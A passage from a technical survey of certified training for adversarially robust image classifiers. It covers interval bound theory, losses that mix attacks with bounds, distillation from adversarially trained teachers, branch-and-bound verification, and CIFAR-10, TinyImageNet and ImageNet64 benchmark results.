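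A further theorem suggests why narrow layers are a problem. Suppose a linear layer compresses d inputs to k values along random perpendicular directions, and the next layer reconstructs the inputs. If the data lie in those k directions, each point is reconstructed perfectly, but the box around it grows. For k = 50 and a very large d, IBP makes each interval about 32 times as wide, and even the smallest possible box is about 5.6 times as wide. On CIFAR-10 test images, doubling the width raised IBP's certified accuracy slightly at 2/255, from 55.85% to 56.18%, but lowered it slightly at 8/255, from 34.17% to 33.98%.

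### What intervals can and cannot certify in principle

Despite the restrictions on linear networks, an accurate network can pass an interval test. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved this in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box inside the set lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

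The tightness of IBP's bounds depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes. Baader and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For inputs in that interval, IBP gives an output range of 0 to 1.5 for one network and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the other. Their general construction cuts the target function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from local bumps on a grid, so that interval errors cannot exceed the height of a few slices. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to more activation functions.

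So if an accurate and robust network exists, an equally accurate one that intervals can certify also exists. But Baader and colleagues give no training method and no useful limit on the network's size. The grid in their proof must be fine enough that f hardly changes between neighbouring points. Even with only ten steps for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the grid would have 11^3,072 points.

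Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a seemingly opposite result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, labelled negative, positive and negative. Balls around neighbouring points touch when the radius reaches 1. No ReLU network, whatever its depth or width, lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1.

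The function 1 − |x| has the right sign at every such radius. As a network it is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and on the ball from −r to r IBP gives it a lower bound of 1 − 2r, which is positive only for r below 0.5. IBP can certify other networks at larger radii, but it cannot certify any network at every radius below 1. A network certified at all of them would have to output zero at both −1 and 1, where its sign changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network has the same output at two such points, IBP's bounds on some interval strictly between them also include that output. IBP therefore cannot certify the network on some ball around 0 with radius below 1.

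The two theorems are consistent because the choice of network can depend on the radius. Suppose the radius is fixed at 0.99 before the network is chosen. A continuous function can equal 1 up to a distance of 0.99 from zero and −1 beyond a distance of 1.01. By the theorem of Baader and colleagues with δ = 0.5, some network approximates this function closely enough for IBP to certify all three points at that radius. The impossibility theorem only implies that this network fails at some radius between 0.99 and 1. Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks, but researchers train for a fixed radius, and their theorem does not apply if the balls stay apart.

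Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that does hold at a fixed radius, for networks with a single hidden layer. IBP cannot certify such a network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, at any radius α of at most 1. At α = 0.5, the limit applies from nine points onwards. One hidden layer is enough to classify any number of these points robustly, so the limit comes from the interval analysis. The result is consistent with the universal approximation result of Baader and colleagues, whose construction uses more layers. Mirman and colleagues note that two hidden layers are enough.

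In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked whether tighter bounds would remove such limits. They require the network to compute a given function exactly and the bounds to be exact too. Under IBP, this is impossible even for some convex, piecewise linear functions of one variable. Tighter relaxations can handle more functions of one variable, and may allow exponentially more networks that compute the same function. That could make a suitable network easier to find, though it is not a result about training. With several inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot handle all convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions, a class that includes the maximum of two inputs. These findings are compatible with universal approximation, which allows an error of δ.

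### Whether the task itself forces the loss of accuracy

In the striped example from Zhang and colleagues, no classifier could be both accurate and robust, because differently labelled inputs lay within epsilon of each other. Yang and colleagues checked real image datasets for this problem in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) and found that differently labelled images were more than twice the usual epsilon apart, so the epsilon-balls around them do not overlap.

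A classifier that is correct throughout every ball therefore exists for these images. One such classifier scores each class as minus the distance to the nearest image of that class. If images of different classes are at least s apart, then anywhere in an image's ball the true class is at most epsilon away and every other class is at least s − epsilon away. Every margin is then at least s − 2·epsilon, which is positive. The scores are continuous, so by universal approximation some network has nearly the same scores and passes the interval test on every ball. So neither robustness nor interval certification requires any loss of accuracy on these images.

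However, this classifier uses the labels of the test images. A real learner has only the training images and must guess where the classes lie between them. Robustness makes this harder. If two classes on a line are separated by a gap of width s, a boundary anywhere in the gap gives perfect standard accuracy. For perfect certified accuracy, the boundary must stay at least epsilon away from both classes, which leaves a width of s − 2·epsilon. A learner may need many more examples to place the boundary that precisely, and separation alone doesn't determine how many. The measured separation also applies only to the images in the collection. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but not increase it, and some photographs are ambiguous even to people.

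Adversarial training gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost for reasons other than the bounds. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Mao and colleagues, the PGD-trained network's standard accuracy fell from 81.2% at 2/255 to 69.3% at 8/255, although its training loss contained no interval bounds. This drop of about 12 points must come from the harder task, the limited data, the network's capacity or the optimiser. At 8/255 the IBP-trained network was another 27 points lower. Most of that gap probably comes from making the network easy to certify, and the approximation theorem is a reason to hope that better training could recover some of it.

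## Losses that combine attacks with certified bounds

Since 2020, researchers have increasingly trained networks on a loss between the adversarial loss and the certified loss, to keep more of the accuracy of adversarial training while still being able to verify the network. After training, they prove robustness with a stronger verifier, which can spend minutes on each test image. The network only has to be simple enough for that verifier, so training does not have to make interval arithmetic nearly exact.

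Unlike a certified loss, a combined loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the exact worst-case loss, so a value below log 2 does not prove that the network classifies the whole ball correctly. The earlier network with one input and the margin 0.8 − ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(−x) shows this on the ball from −1 to 1. An attack that starts at a negative x ends at −1, where the margin is 0.3. Interval bounds on the interval from −1 to −0.8 confirm that the margin is at least 0.3 there, which gives a loss of about 0.55. But the network misclassifies x = 1, where the loss is about 0.80.

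The certificates remain sound because the verifier checks the whole ball and does not use the training loss. If that loss was a poor estimate of the worst-case loss, the verifier certifies fewer images.

### Bounds for the first layers and an attack for the rest

One way to combine the two approaches is to compute bounds up to some layer and run an attack from there on. Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev did this in 2020 with COLT, which trains a network in stages. At each stage, COLT computes a zonotope that contains every value an intermediate layer can take for inputs in the ball. It then searches the zonotope for the point with the highest loss and trains the later layers on that point.

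*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) compares COLT's published results on CIFAR-10 with those of Shi and colleagues' version of interval training. At a radius of 2/255, COLT certified more of the test images (60.5% against 52.85%) and had higher standard accuracy (78.4% against 66.84%). At 8/255, it certified fewer (27.5% against 34.97%). Mao and colleagues found that COLT makes interval bounds about ten times as tight as PGD training does, but much less tight than interval training does. That may not be tight enough for a verifier to succeed at the larger radius.

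TAPS, which Yuhao Mao and three colleagues introduced in 2023, uses intervals for the first part of the network. Write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the first part and g the second. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound h̲ and an upper bound h̄ on the values of h over the ball. The trainer then runs PGD inside this box to approximate

$$\max_{\underline h \,\le\, v \,\le\, \overline h} L(g(v), y)$$

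The exact maximum over the box would be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the box contains every value of h that an input in the ball can produce. PGD usually finds a lower value. Melis and colleagues explain that this underestimate can offset part of the overestimate from the intervals, so the result may be above or below the exact worst-case loss.

The weights of the first part affect this loss only by moving the edges of the box, so training requires a rule for passing the gradient at the attack point v back to the bounds h̲ and h̄. De Palma identifies this gradient connection as TAPS's refinement of the earlier approach.

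### Intervals over a small box

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, keeps interval arithmetic for the whole network but applies it to a small part of the ball. For each training image, it goes through these steps:

1. Run PGD on the whole ball and keep the point x_adv with the highest loss.
2. Set a smaller radius τ = λ·epsilon, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
3. Clip each coordinate of x_adv so that it differs from x by at most epsilon − τ. The result is the centre of the small box.
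4. Pass the box of radius τ around this centre through the network, and compute the cross-entropy on the resulting margin bounds.

Suppose a pixel has the value 120, epsilon is 8 and λ is 0.1, so τ is 0.8. If the attack moves the pixel to 128, the centre is clipped to 127.2 and the small box runs from 126.4 to 128. If the attack moves it to 123, the centre needs no clipping and the box runs from 122.2 to 123.8. The small box always lies inside the ball and contains the attack point.

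Take the earlier network with two hidden neurons, at x = (0.5, 0.4) and epsilon = 0.1. An attack that starts at x ends at (0.5, 0.3), where the margin is 0.3, the lowest in the ball. With λ = 0.5, the small box allows x₁ from 0.45 to 0.55 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.4, so it contains this worst point. Interval arithmetic with elision gives a margin bound of 0.2 on the small box and 0.1 on the full ball. The small box therefore reduces the bound's error from 0.2 to 0.1.

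Shrinking the input box usually narrows the output interval more than proportionally. Affine layers shrink an interval's width in proportion, but many ReLUs shrink it further. If a ReLU's input lies between −2.5 and 0.5, its output can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the input interval is a third as wide, from −1.5 to −0.5, the output is always 0. Müller and colleagues prove that when ReLU inputs are more often negative than positive, the average output width grows faster than the input width. In the trained networks they examined, most ReLUs were inactive, and the width at the network's output grew roughly exponentially with the size of the input box.

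They also compared networks trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Interval bounds on the full ball left 65.5% of the ReLUs unstable in a PGD-trained network, 3.67% in a SABR-trained one and 1.18% in an IBP-trained one. The first figure overstates the true share, because loose bounds make stable ReLUs look unstable. On unperturbed images, 35.9% of the ReLUs were active in the SABR-trained network, almost as many as in the PGD-trained one, while 26.2% were active in the IBP-trained one. SABR therefore made the network nearly as stable as IBP did while keeping more ReLUs active.

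At 2/255, SABR certified 62.84% of CIFAR-10 test images with a standard accuracy of 79.24%, beating COLT on both measures. At 8/255, it certified 35.13%, hardly more than the 34.97% for interval training, but its standard accuracy was 52.38%, compared with 48.94% for interval training.

SABR achieves these results even though its bounds cover very little of the ball. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues set λ to 0.05, so in 3,072 dimensions the small box occupies about 10 to the power −3,997 of the ball's volume. For the method to work, the attack has to find the right region, and the weights that tighten the bounds there have to tighten them elsewhere too. STAPS, a variant of TAPS, applies its interval propagation and its attack to SABR's small box instead of the full ball.

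### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argue that the exact way of combining attacks and bounds matters little. In their view, a good method needs a single parameter that can set the loss anywhere between the adversarial loss and the certified loss. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets three conditions for every example:

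- L_α is never below the adversarial loss or above the certified loss, for any α from 0 to 1.
- L_α is continuous in α and increases with it.
- L_0 is the adversarial loss and L_1 is the certified loss.

SABR meets these conditions with α = λ. At λ = 0 its box shrinks to the attack point, and at λ = 1 it fills the ball. If the attack finds the worst point in the ball, the adversarial loss equals the exact worst-case loss, and by the first condition L_α cannot be lower. An expressive loss therefore underestimates the worst case only when the attack has missed the worst point, though the trainer cannot tell when that happens.

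To test their claim, De Palma and colleagues built three very simple expressive losses. Let m_i be the margin over class i at the attack point and m̲_i its interval bound over the whole ball. CC-IBP, named after convex combinations, mixes the margins before computing the cross-entropy:

$$L_{CC} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-[(1-\alpha)\, m_i \,+\, \alpha\, \underline m_i]}\Big)$$

MTL-IBP treats robustness to attacks and verifiability as two tasks, in the manner of multi-task learning, and mixes the two losses. Exp-IBP mixes their logarithms, which puts α in the exponents:

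$$L_{MTL} = (1-\alpha)\, L_{adv} + \alpha\, L_{cert}, \qquad L_{Exp} = L_{adv}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{cert}^{\,\alpha}$$

For the same α, MTL-IBP is never smaller than CC-IBP. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, so its value at a weighted average of two sets of margins (CC-IBP) is at most the same weighted average of the two cross-entropies (MTL-IBP). MTL-IBP is also never smaller than Exp-IBP, because a weighted arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean.

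The first case in the table is the earlier three-class example, where the attack ended at margins of 1.2 and 2.5 and the bounds were 0.5 and 1.0. The second is a two-class network with a margin of 3 at the attack point but a very loose bound of −20.

| Loss | Close bounds, α = 0.5 | Loose bound, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.324 | 0.049 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.470 | 0.052 |
| CC-IBP | 0.471 | 0.061 |
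| MTL-IBP | 0.502 | 0.248 |
| Certified | 0.680 | 20.0 |

When the bounds are close, the three mixtures are nearly equal. When the bound is loose, the certified loss is the largest part of MTL-IBP even at a weight of 0.01. The gradient of MTL-IBP then also raises the bound about 17 times as strongly as that of CC-IBP, because CC-IBP's gradient with respect to the bound shrinks once the mixed margin is well above zero. The same α can therefore give very different amounts of regularisation in different methods.

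Gowal and colleagues had earlier combined the interval loss with the ordinary loss at x, whereas MTL-IBP uses the loss at the attack point. In 2021, Jiameng Fan and Wenchao Li weighted adversarial and interval losses equally, in a staged procedure like COLT's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds certified 26.22% of the images for their network, compared with 34.61% for MTL-IBP at the same weight of 0.5. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the staged procedure and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties. They also keep α constant throughout training. Their attack usually takes a single step, so the adversarial part adds little computation, though they use eight steps for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

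### From α = 0 to α = 1

Training with this loss is adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with intermediate values of α and measured their accuracy on the first 1,000 test images.

Standard accuracy falls steadily as α rises, while accuracy under attack rises and then falls in some settings. Certified accuracy generally keeps rising with α when the verifier uses interval bounds alone, except for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255, but it can peak at an intermediate α under branch and bound. Below the peak, the networks are accurate and may well be robust, but the verifier runs out of time before it can prove this. Above it, the networks are easy to verify but misclassify more images, which no verifier can certify.

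Müller and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied λ in SABR from 1 down to 0.0125. They tested each network with interval bounds, DeepPoly's linear bounds and a branch-and-bound verifier. At λ = 1, the three verifiers certified almost the same images. As λ fell, certified accuracy dropped quickly with interval bounds, even though training still used them. It dropped more slowly with DeepPoly and rose at first with branch and bound. The benefit of a combined loss therefore depends on having a strong verifier. If only interval bounds were available at test time, a λ near 1 would work better.

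The best α also depends on the radius. Branch and bound is less effective at large radii, so training has to make the network easier to verify there. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance between standard and certified accuracy near 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP. This order matches the loose-bound example, in which MTL-IBP gives the most weight to the bound and Exp-IBP the least. For Exp-IBP at 2/255, values only slightly away from 0.1 gave clearly worse results.

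### How much the form of the loss matters

Müller and colleagues designed SABR to estimate the exact worst-case loss more accurately, and it seems natural to expect a better estimate to give a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this on a held-out 20% of CIFAR-10's training images. For 100 of these images, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin, which gives a much tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss than intervals do. They then looked for the α whose network had the lowest sum of this bound and the standard loss.

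At 2/255, the best networks came from training losses above the tighter bound, and therefore above the exact worst-case loss. Other values of α estimated the worst-case loss more accurately but produced worse networks. At 8/255, the best training losses lay below the tighter bound. This result is harder to interpret, because the exact worst-case loss also lies below that bound and could be close to the training loss. The result at 2/255 makes sense because the loss also has to encourage bounds tight enough for the verifier. Even an exact worst-case loss would reward only robustness, so a robust network with very loose bounds would have a low loss but still fail verification.

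There is fairly strong evidence that any expressive loss works well, but some of it shows the benefit of careful tuning. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, CC-IBP certified 26.39% of the images, compared with the 22.16% previously reported for STAPS, and raised standard accuracy from 28.98% to 38.61%. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it performed about as well as their new losses, so SABR's lower published figures were mostly due to its settings. They chose settings using test accuracy, which they describe as standard practice in the field, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

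Later averages over repeated runs support the comparison. In De Palma's 2026 experiments on TinyImageNet, CC-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all had standard accuracies between 41.1% and 41.3% and certified accuracies between 26.3% and 26.5%. IBP-R, which attacks a ball larger than the test radius and penalises the area of the ReLU relaxations, is not expressive but was almost as good, with 41.10% and 25.95%. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than the others', and in published results at 8/255 it was more than seven points behind. An expressive loss thus seems to matter most at large radii, where the best α is far from zero.

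### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Even the best combined losses leave standard accuracy well below that of adversarial training. Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy through knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student and is used only during training.

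De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last affine layer. Let h(x') be the student's features at a perturbed image and t(x) the teacher's features at the unperturbed one. Ideally, the penalty would be the largest squared distance between h(x') and t(x) over the ball, but this is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss. CC-Dist estimates it as CC-IBP estimates the margins. It moves each interval bound on a feature most of the way towards the feature's value at the attack point,

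$$\underline h^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\, h(x_{adv}) + \alpha\, \underline h, \qquad \overline h^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\, h(x_{adv}) + \alpha\, \overline h$$

and penalises whichever of the two is further from the teacher:

$$R_\alpha = \sum_j \max\Big\{ \big(\underline h^{\alpha}_j - t_j(x)\big)^2,\; \big(\overline h^{\alpha}_j - t_j(x)\big)^2 \Big\}$$

Suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 1, the student's value at the attack point is 0.8, and the interval bounds are 0 and 3. At α = 0.1, the mixed bounds are 0.72 and 1.02, and the penalty is 0.28², or about 0.08. The attack alone would give 0.04, and the interval bounds alone would give 4. The full training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus 5/w times R_α, where w is the number of features. De Palma shows that CC-IBP's mixed margins can be calculated directly from these mixed feature bounds, so both parts of the loss use the same bounds.

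On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 81.59% standard and 64.43% certified accuracy over six runs, while CC-IBP averaged 79.83% and 63.51%. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for either measure. At 8/255, CC-Dist had higher standard accuracy than CC-IBP (55.18% versus 54.13%), but the difference in certified accuracy (35.05% versus 34.89%) was well within the variation between runs.

De Palma also added teacher penalties to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R. The table gives averages over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the others.

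| Loss | Teacher | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified | TinyImageNet at 1/255, standard | TinyImageNet at 1/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | No | 79.83% | 63.51% | 41.31% | 26.45% |
| CC-IBP | Yes | 81.59% | 64.43% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| SABR | No | 79.38% | 63.54% | 41.13% | 26.46% |
| SABR | Yes | 81.22% | 64.33% | 43.92% | 27.31% |
| MTL-IBP | No | 79.87% | 63.21% | 41.20% | 26.37% |
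| MTL-IBP | Yes | 81.69% | 64.09% | 43.85% | 27.26% |
| IBP-R | No | 79.55% | 60.84% | 41.10% | 25.95% |
| IBP-R | Yes | 80.96% | 61.74% | 44.19% | 27.02% |

The teacher raises every accuracy figure. Standard accuracy rises by 1.4 to 3.1 points, clearly more than the variation between runs. Certified accuracy rises by about one point, and the confidence intervals with and without the teacher overlap for every method except CC-IBP and MTL-IBP. Teachers not trained against attacks gave worse results.

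AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, has the student imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. It takes the MTL-IBP loss and replaces the adversarial part:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x) \,\|\, P_s(x_{adv})\big) + \alpha\, L_{cert}$$

P_t(x) is the teacher's class probabilities at the unperturbed image, P_s(x_adv) is the student's at the attack point, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For a fixed attack point, this divergence has the same gradient as the adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. Its derivative with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's.

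This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns the cat from the first example the probabilities 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the divergence is zero when the student's margins at the attack point are 2 and 4. If the target were the true label instead, the loss would keep falling however large the margins became. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother. But when the teacher mislabels a training image, the divergence trains the student to make the same mistake, and only the certified loss uses the true label. The divergence is also not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT is not expressive in the strict sense.

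This form of distillation needs the attack. Melis and colleagues trained students for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 without the certified part of the loss. A student that imitated the teacher only on unperturbed images had a standard accuracy of 89.89%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities at attack points reached 73.62% under AutoAttack.

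They then compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher, training code and verifier.

| Data and radius | Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
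| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT certified more images in all three comparisons, by up to 5.4 points, while CC-Dist had higher standard accuracy. However, both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. They point out that the interval weight and L1 penalty matched De Palma's, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. They report a similar trend with other teachers.

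De Palma's results suggest that this caveat is important. His CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 27.61% on TinyImageNet, and AD-CERT leads those averages by less than one point. In the rerun at 2/255, CC-Dist's accuracy under attack exceeds its certified accuracy by ten points, compared with about six in De Palma's runs. The wider gap suggests that the network was too weakly regularised for the verifier, which a larger α might have corrected. The comparison shows that AD-CERT works well with its own settings, but not that output probabilities are generally a better target than features.

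### Certified losses in adversarial training

Interval bounds can also improve adversarial training when nobody needs a certificate. Adversarial training is much faster with a single-step attack than with PGD, but the resulting networks can suddenly lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD while still resisting the single-step attack. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a single-step attack showed the same symptoms.

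A single gradient step finds the worst point reliably only if the loss is nearly linear within the ball. Researchers have made the step more reliable by starting it from a random point and changing its size. N-FGSM, for example, adds noise of up to twice the ball's radius before the step and does not project the final point back into the ball. Against stronger attacks, single-step training usually also needs an explicit penalty on non-linearity.

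In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and colleagues examined whether interval bounds could serve this purpose. They first measured the interval loss of CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained adversarially, without bounds. The loss was lower for networks trained with more attack steps. As the radius grew, it fell for networks trained with five or ten PGD steps but rose for those trained with N-FGSM. Tight intervals and near-linearity tend to occur together, probably because both depend on having few unstable ReLUs. A network with none is exactly linear throughout the ball.

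They then trained with Exp-IBP, choosing α for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. This prevented catastrophic overfitting in settings common in research on single-step training. In a few of those settings, training with Exp-IBP and a one-step attack matched or beat training with five PGD steps. The method did relatively better with shallower networks and longer training. On CIFAR-10 at large radii, even pure IBP training gave higher accuracy under attack than training with ten PGD steps.

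The two extra passes for the interval bounds offset part of the time saved by the single-step attack. De Palma and colleagues therefore also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that replaces the interval loss and needs only one extra pass. ForwAbs also prevented catastrophic overfitting, with markedly less computation.

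## Results: how certified accuracy is measured and where it stands

After a network is trained with a combined loss, a verifier has to certify its predictions image by image, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

### Verifying a network after training

The most successful verifier is α,β-CROWN, which won the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025, as Le and Cao note in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). For each test image, a typical evaluation goes through these steps:

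1. Check that the network classifies the unperturbed image correctly. If it doesn't, the image cannot count.
2. Search the ball with an attack. A misclassified point disproves the property.
3. Compute interval bounds on the margins. If some bound is not positive, compute tighter linear bounds such as CROWN's.
4. If that also fails, divide the problem into smaller cases by branch and bound.

Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU and splits the inputs into two cases, those that make it active and those that make it inactive. The ReLU is linear within each case, so it adds no error to the bound. A case is settled if its bound is positive; otherwise the verifier splits it on another ReLU. The image is certified once every case is settled.

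The earlier network with two hidden neurons shows the effect. Its margin is h₂ − h₁ − 0.3, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At x = (0.5, 0.4) with epsilon raised to 0.2, the input of h₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.5, and h₁ is the only unstable neuron. Interval arithmetic bounds the margin by −0.3 and CROWN by −0.05, so neither can certify the prediction. Splitting h₁ gives two cases:

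- If h₁ is active, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.3. This is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at least 0.2.
- If h₁ is inactive, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.2.

Both bounds are positive, so a single split certifies the prediction.

The second bound is lower than necessary because the value 0.2 occurs at (0.3, 0.2), where h₁ is active, so the point lies outside the case. A verifier can account for the case condition x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 by adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin, with β ≥ 0. Within the case, this cannot raise the margin, so the minimum of the sum over the whole ball is still a valid bound. With β = 1, the sum is 2x₁ − 0.3 and the bound rises to 0.3. De Palma describes the leading verifiers as combining fast linear bounds with multipliers like β, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation.

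Each additional unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so evaluations set a time limit. An image that reaches the limit counts as not certified, as does one for which an attack succeeds. De Palma allows 600 seconds per image, and Kaulen and colleagues allow 1,000.

The time limit matters little. When Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the set of best networks stayed the same, while the total time to verify the MTL-IBP networks at a radius of 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. On TinyImageNet, they needed 250 seconds to keep the set the same. They recommend that researchers train networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing more time to certify a few extra images.

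Using branch and bound at all matters much more, at least for small radii. For the MTL-IBP network published with the expressive losses, CROWN's bounds certify 51.35% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and branch and bound certifies 63.24%. At 8/255 the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%. Certified accuracies from different verifiers are therefore hard to compare at 2/255 but fairly easy at 8/255.

### The standard benchmarks and current results

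Nearly all recent papers report results for CNN7, the seven-layer network used in the earlier comparisons. On CIFAR-10 it has about as many weights as the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2018. The usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. A few papers also report results for ImageNet64, which has the thousand classes of ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 × 64, at a radius of 1/255.

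The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. Melis and colleagues collected most of the figures. The IBP figures and the first row for MTL-IBP come from CTBench, for which Mao, Balauca and Vechev implemented the main methods in one library and tuned each by grid search, with up to 250 evaluations. SortNet, a different kind of network, comes from a 2022 paper by Bohang Zhang and colleagues. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs.

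| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 | – |
| MTL-IBP | CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | – |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 | – |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 28.62 / 14.12 |
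| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 | – |
| SortNet | Bohang Zhang and colleagues | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 | – |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy differs slightly from the figures in the direct comparison with CC-Dist, which Melis and colleagues evaluated separately. They call AD-CERT the best method for ReLU networks in every setting they tested. That no longer holds on TinyImageNet, where the retuned MTL-IBP network from an August 2026 preprint has a certified accuracy about 2.5 points higher.

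Combining attacks with bounds has greatly improved certified accuracy at small radii. In CTBench, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 9 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 and 8 points higher on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 it is only 0.56 points higher, although AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 5 points higher.

A better verifier could improve these results only slightly, so any larger gain has to come from training a different network. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, the AD-CERT network still classifies 68.39% of test images correctly, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 3.3 points more. The possible gain is less than one point at 8/255 and about three points on TinyImageNet.

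Results on MNIST are even closer together. At a radius of 0.3, AD-CERT certifies 93.98% of the digits and CTBench's IBP network 93.80%. Kaulen and colleagues certified 94.00% with plain IBP, and suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark.

### The figures from 2018

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues reported verified errors of 49.98% at 2/255 and 67.96% at 8/255, which correspond to certified accuracies of 50.02% and 32.04%. On ImageNet64, their verified error was 93.87%, for a certified accuracy of 6.13%. AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 15 points higher than theirs at 2/255, but less than 4 points higher at 8/255. The 15-point gap overstates the progress since 2018, because the convex bound of Wong and colleagues gave better results at 2/255 than Gowal and colleagues' method, as they acknowledge.

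On ImageNet64, certified accuracy has more than doubled, though the verifier may account for part of the increase. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds alone there because a complete solver was too slow for their network, while De Palma used branch and bound. The verifier cannot be the only cause, since standard accuracy also rose, from 15.96% to 28.62%.

Later groups have exceeded the CIFAR-10 figures using interval bounds as the only certified loss. Shi and colleagues did so in 2021, and CTBench has since done slightly better, as have Kaulen and colleagues. These networks use batch normalisation and the newer initialisation, so their results confirm the level that interval training can reach but do not replicate the 2018 recipe. The comparison is still less direct for ImageNet64, because De Palma changed the loss and the architecture as well as the verifier.

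Published results seem hard to reproduce closely enough to support the small differences in the results table. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings in their own library and certified them without branch and bound. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, they obtained a certified accuracy of 32.33%, compared with the published 34.64%. For Shi and colleagues' IBP settings, they obtained 33.63%, compared with 34.97%. They call such differences negligible, and the networks behave similarly overall, but the 2.3-point gap for MTL-IBP is about three times the difference between the best and worst ReLU networks in the table at that radius.

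### Why SortNet leads at the larger radius

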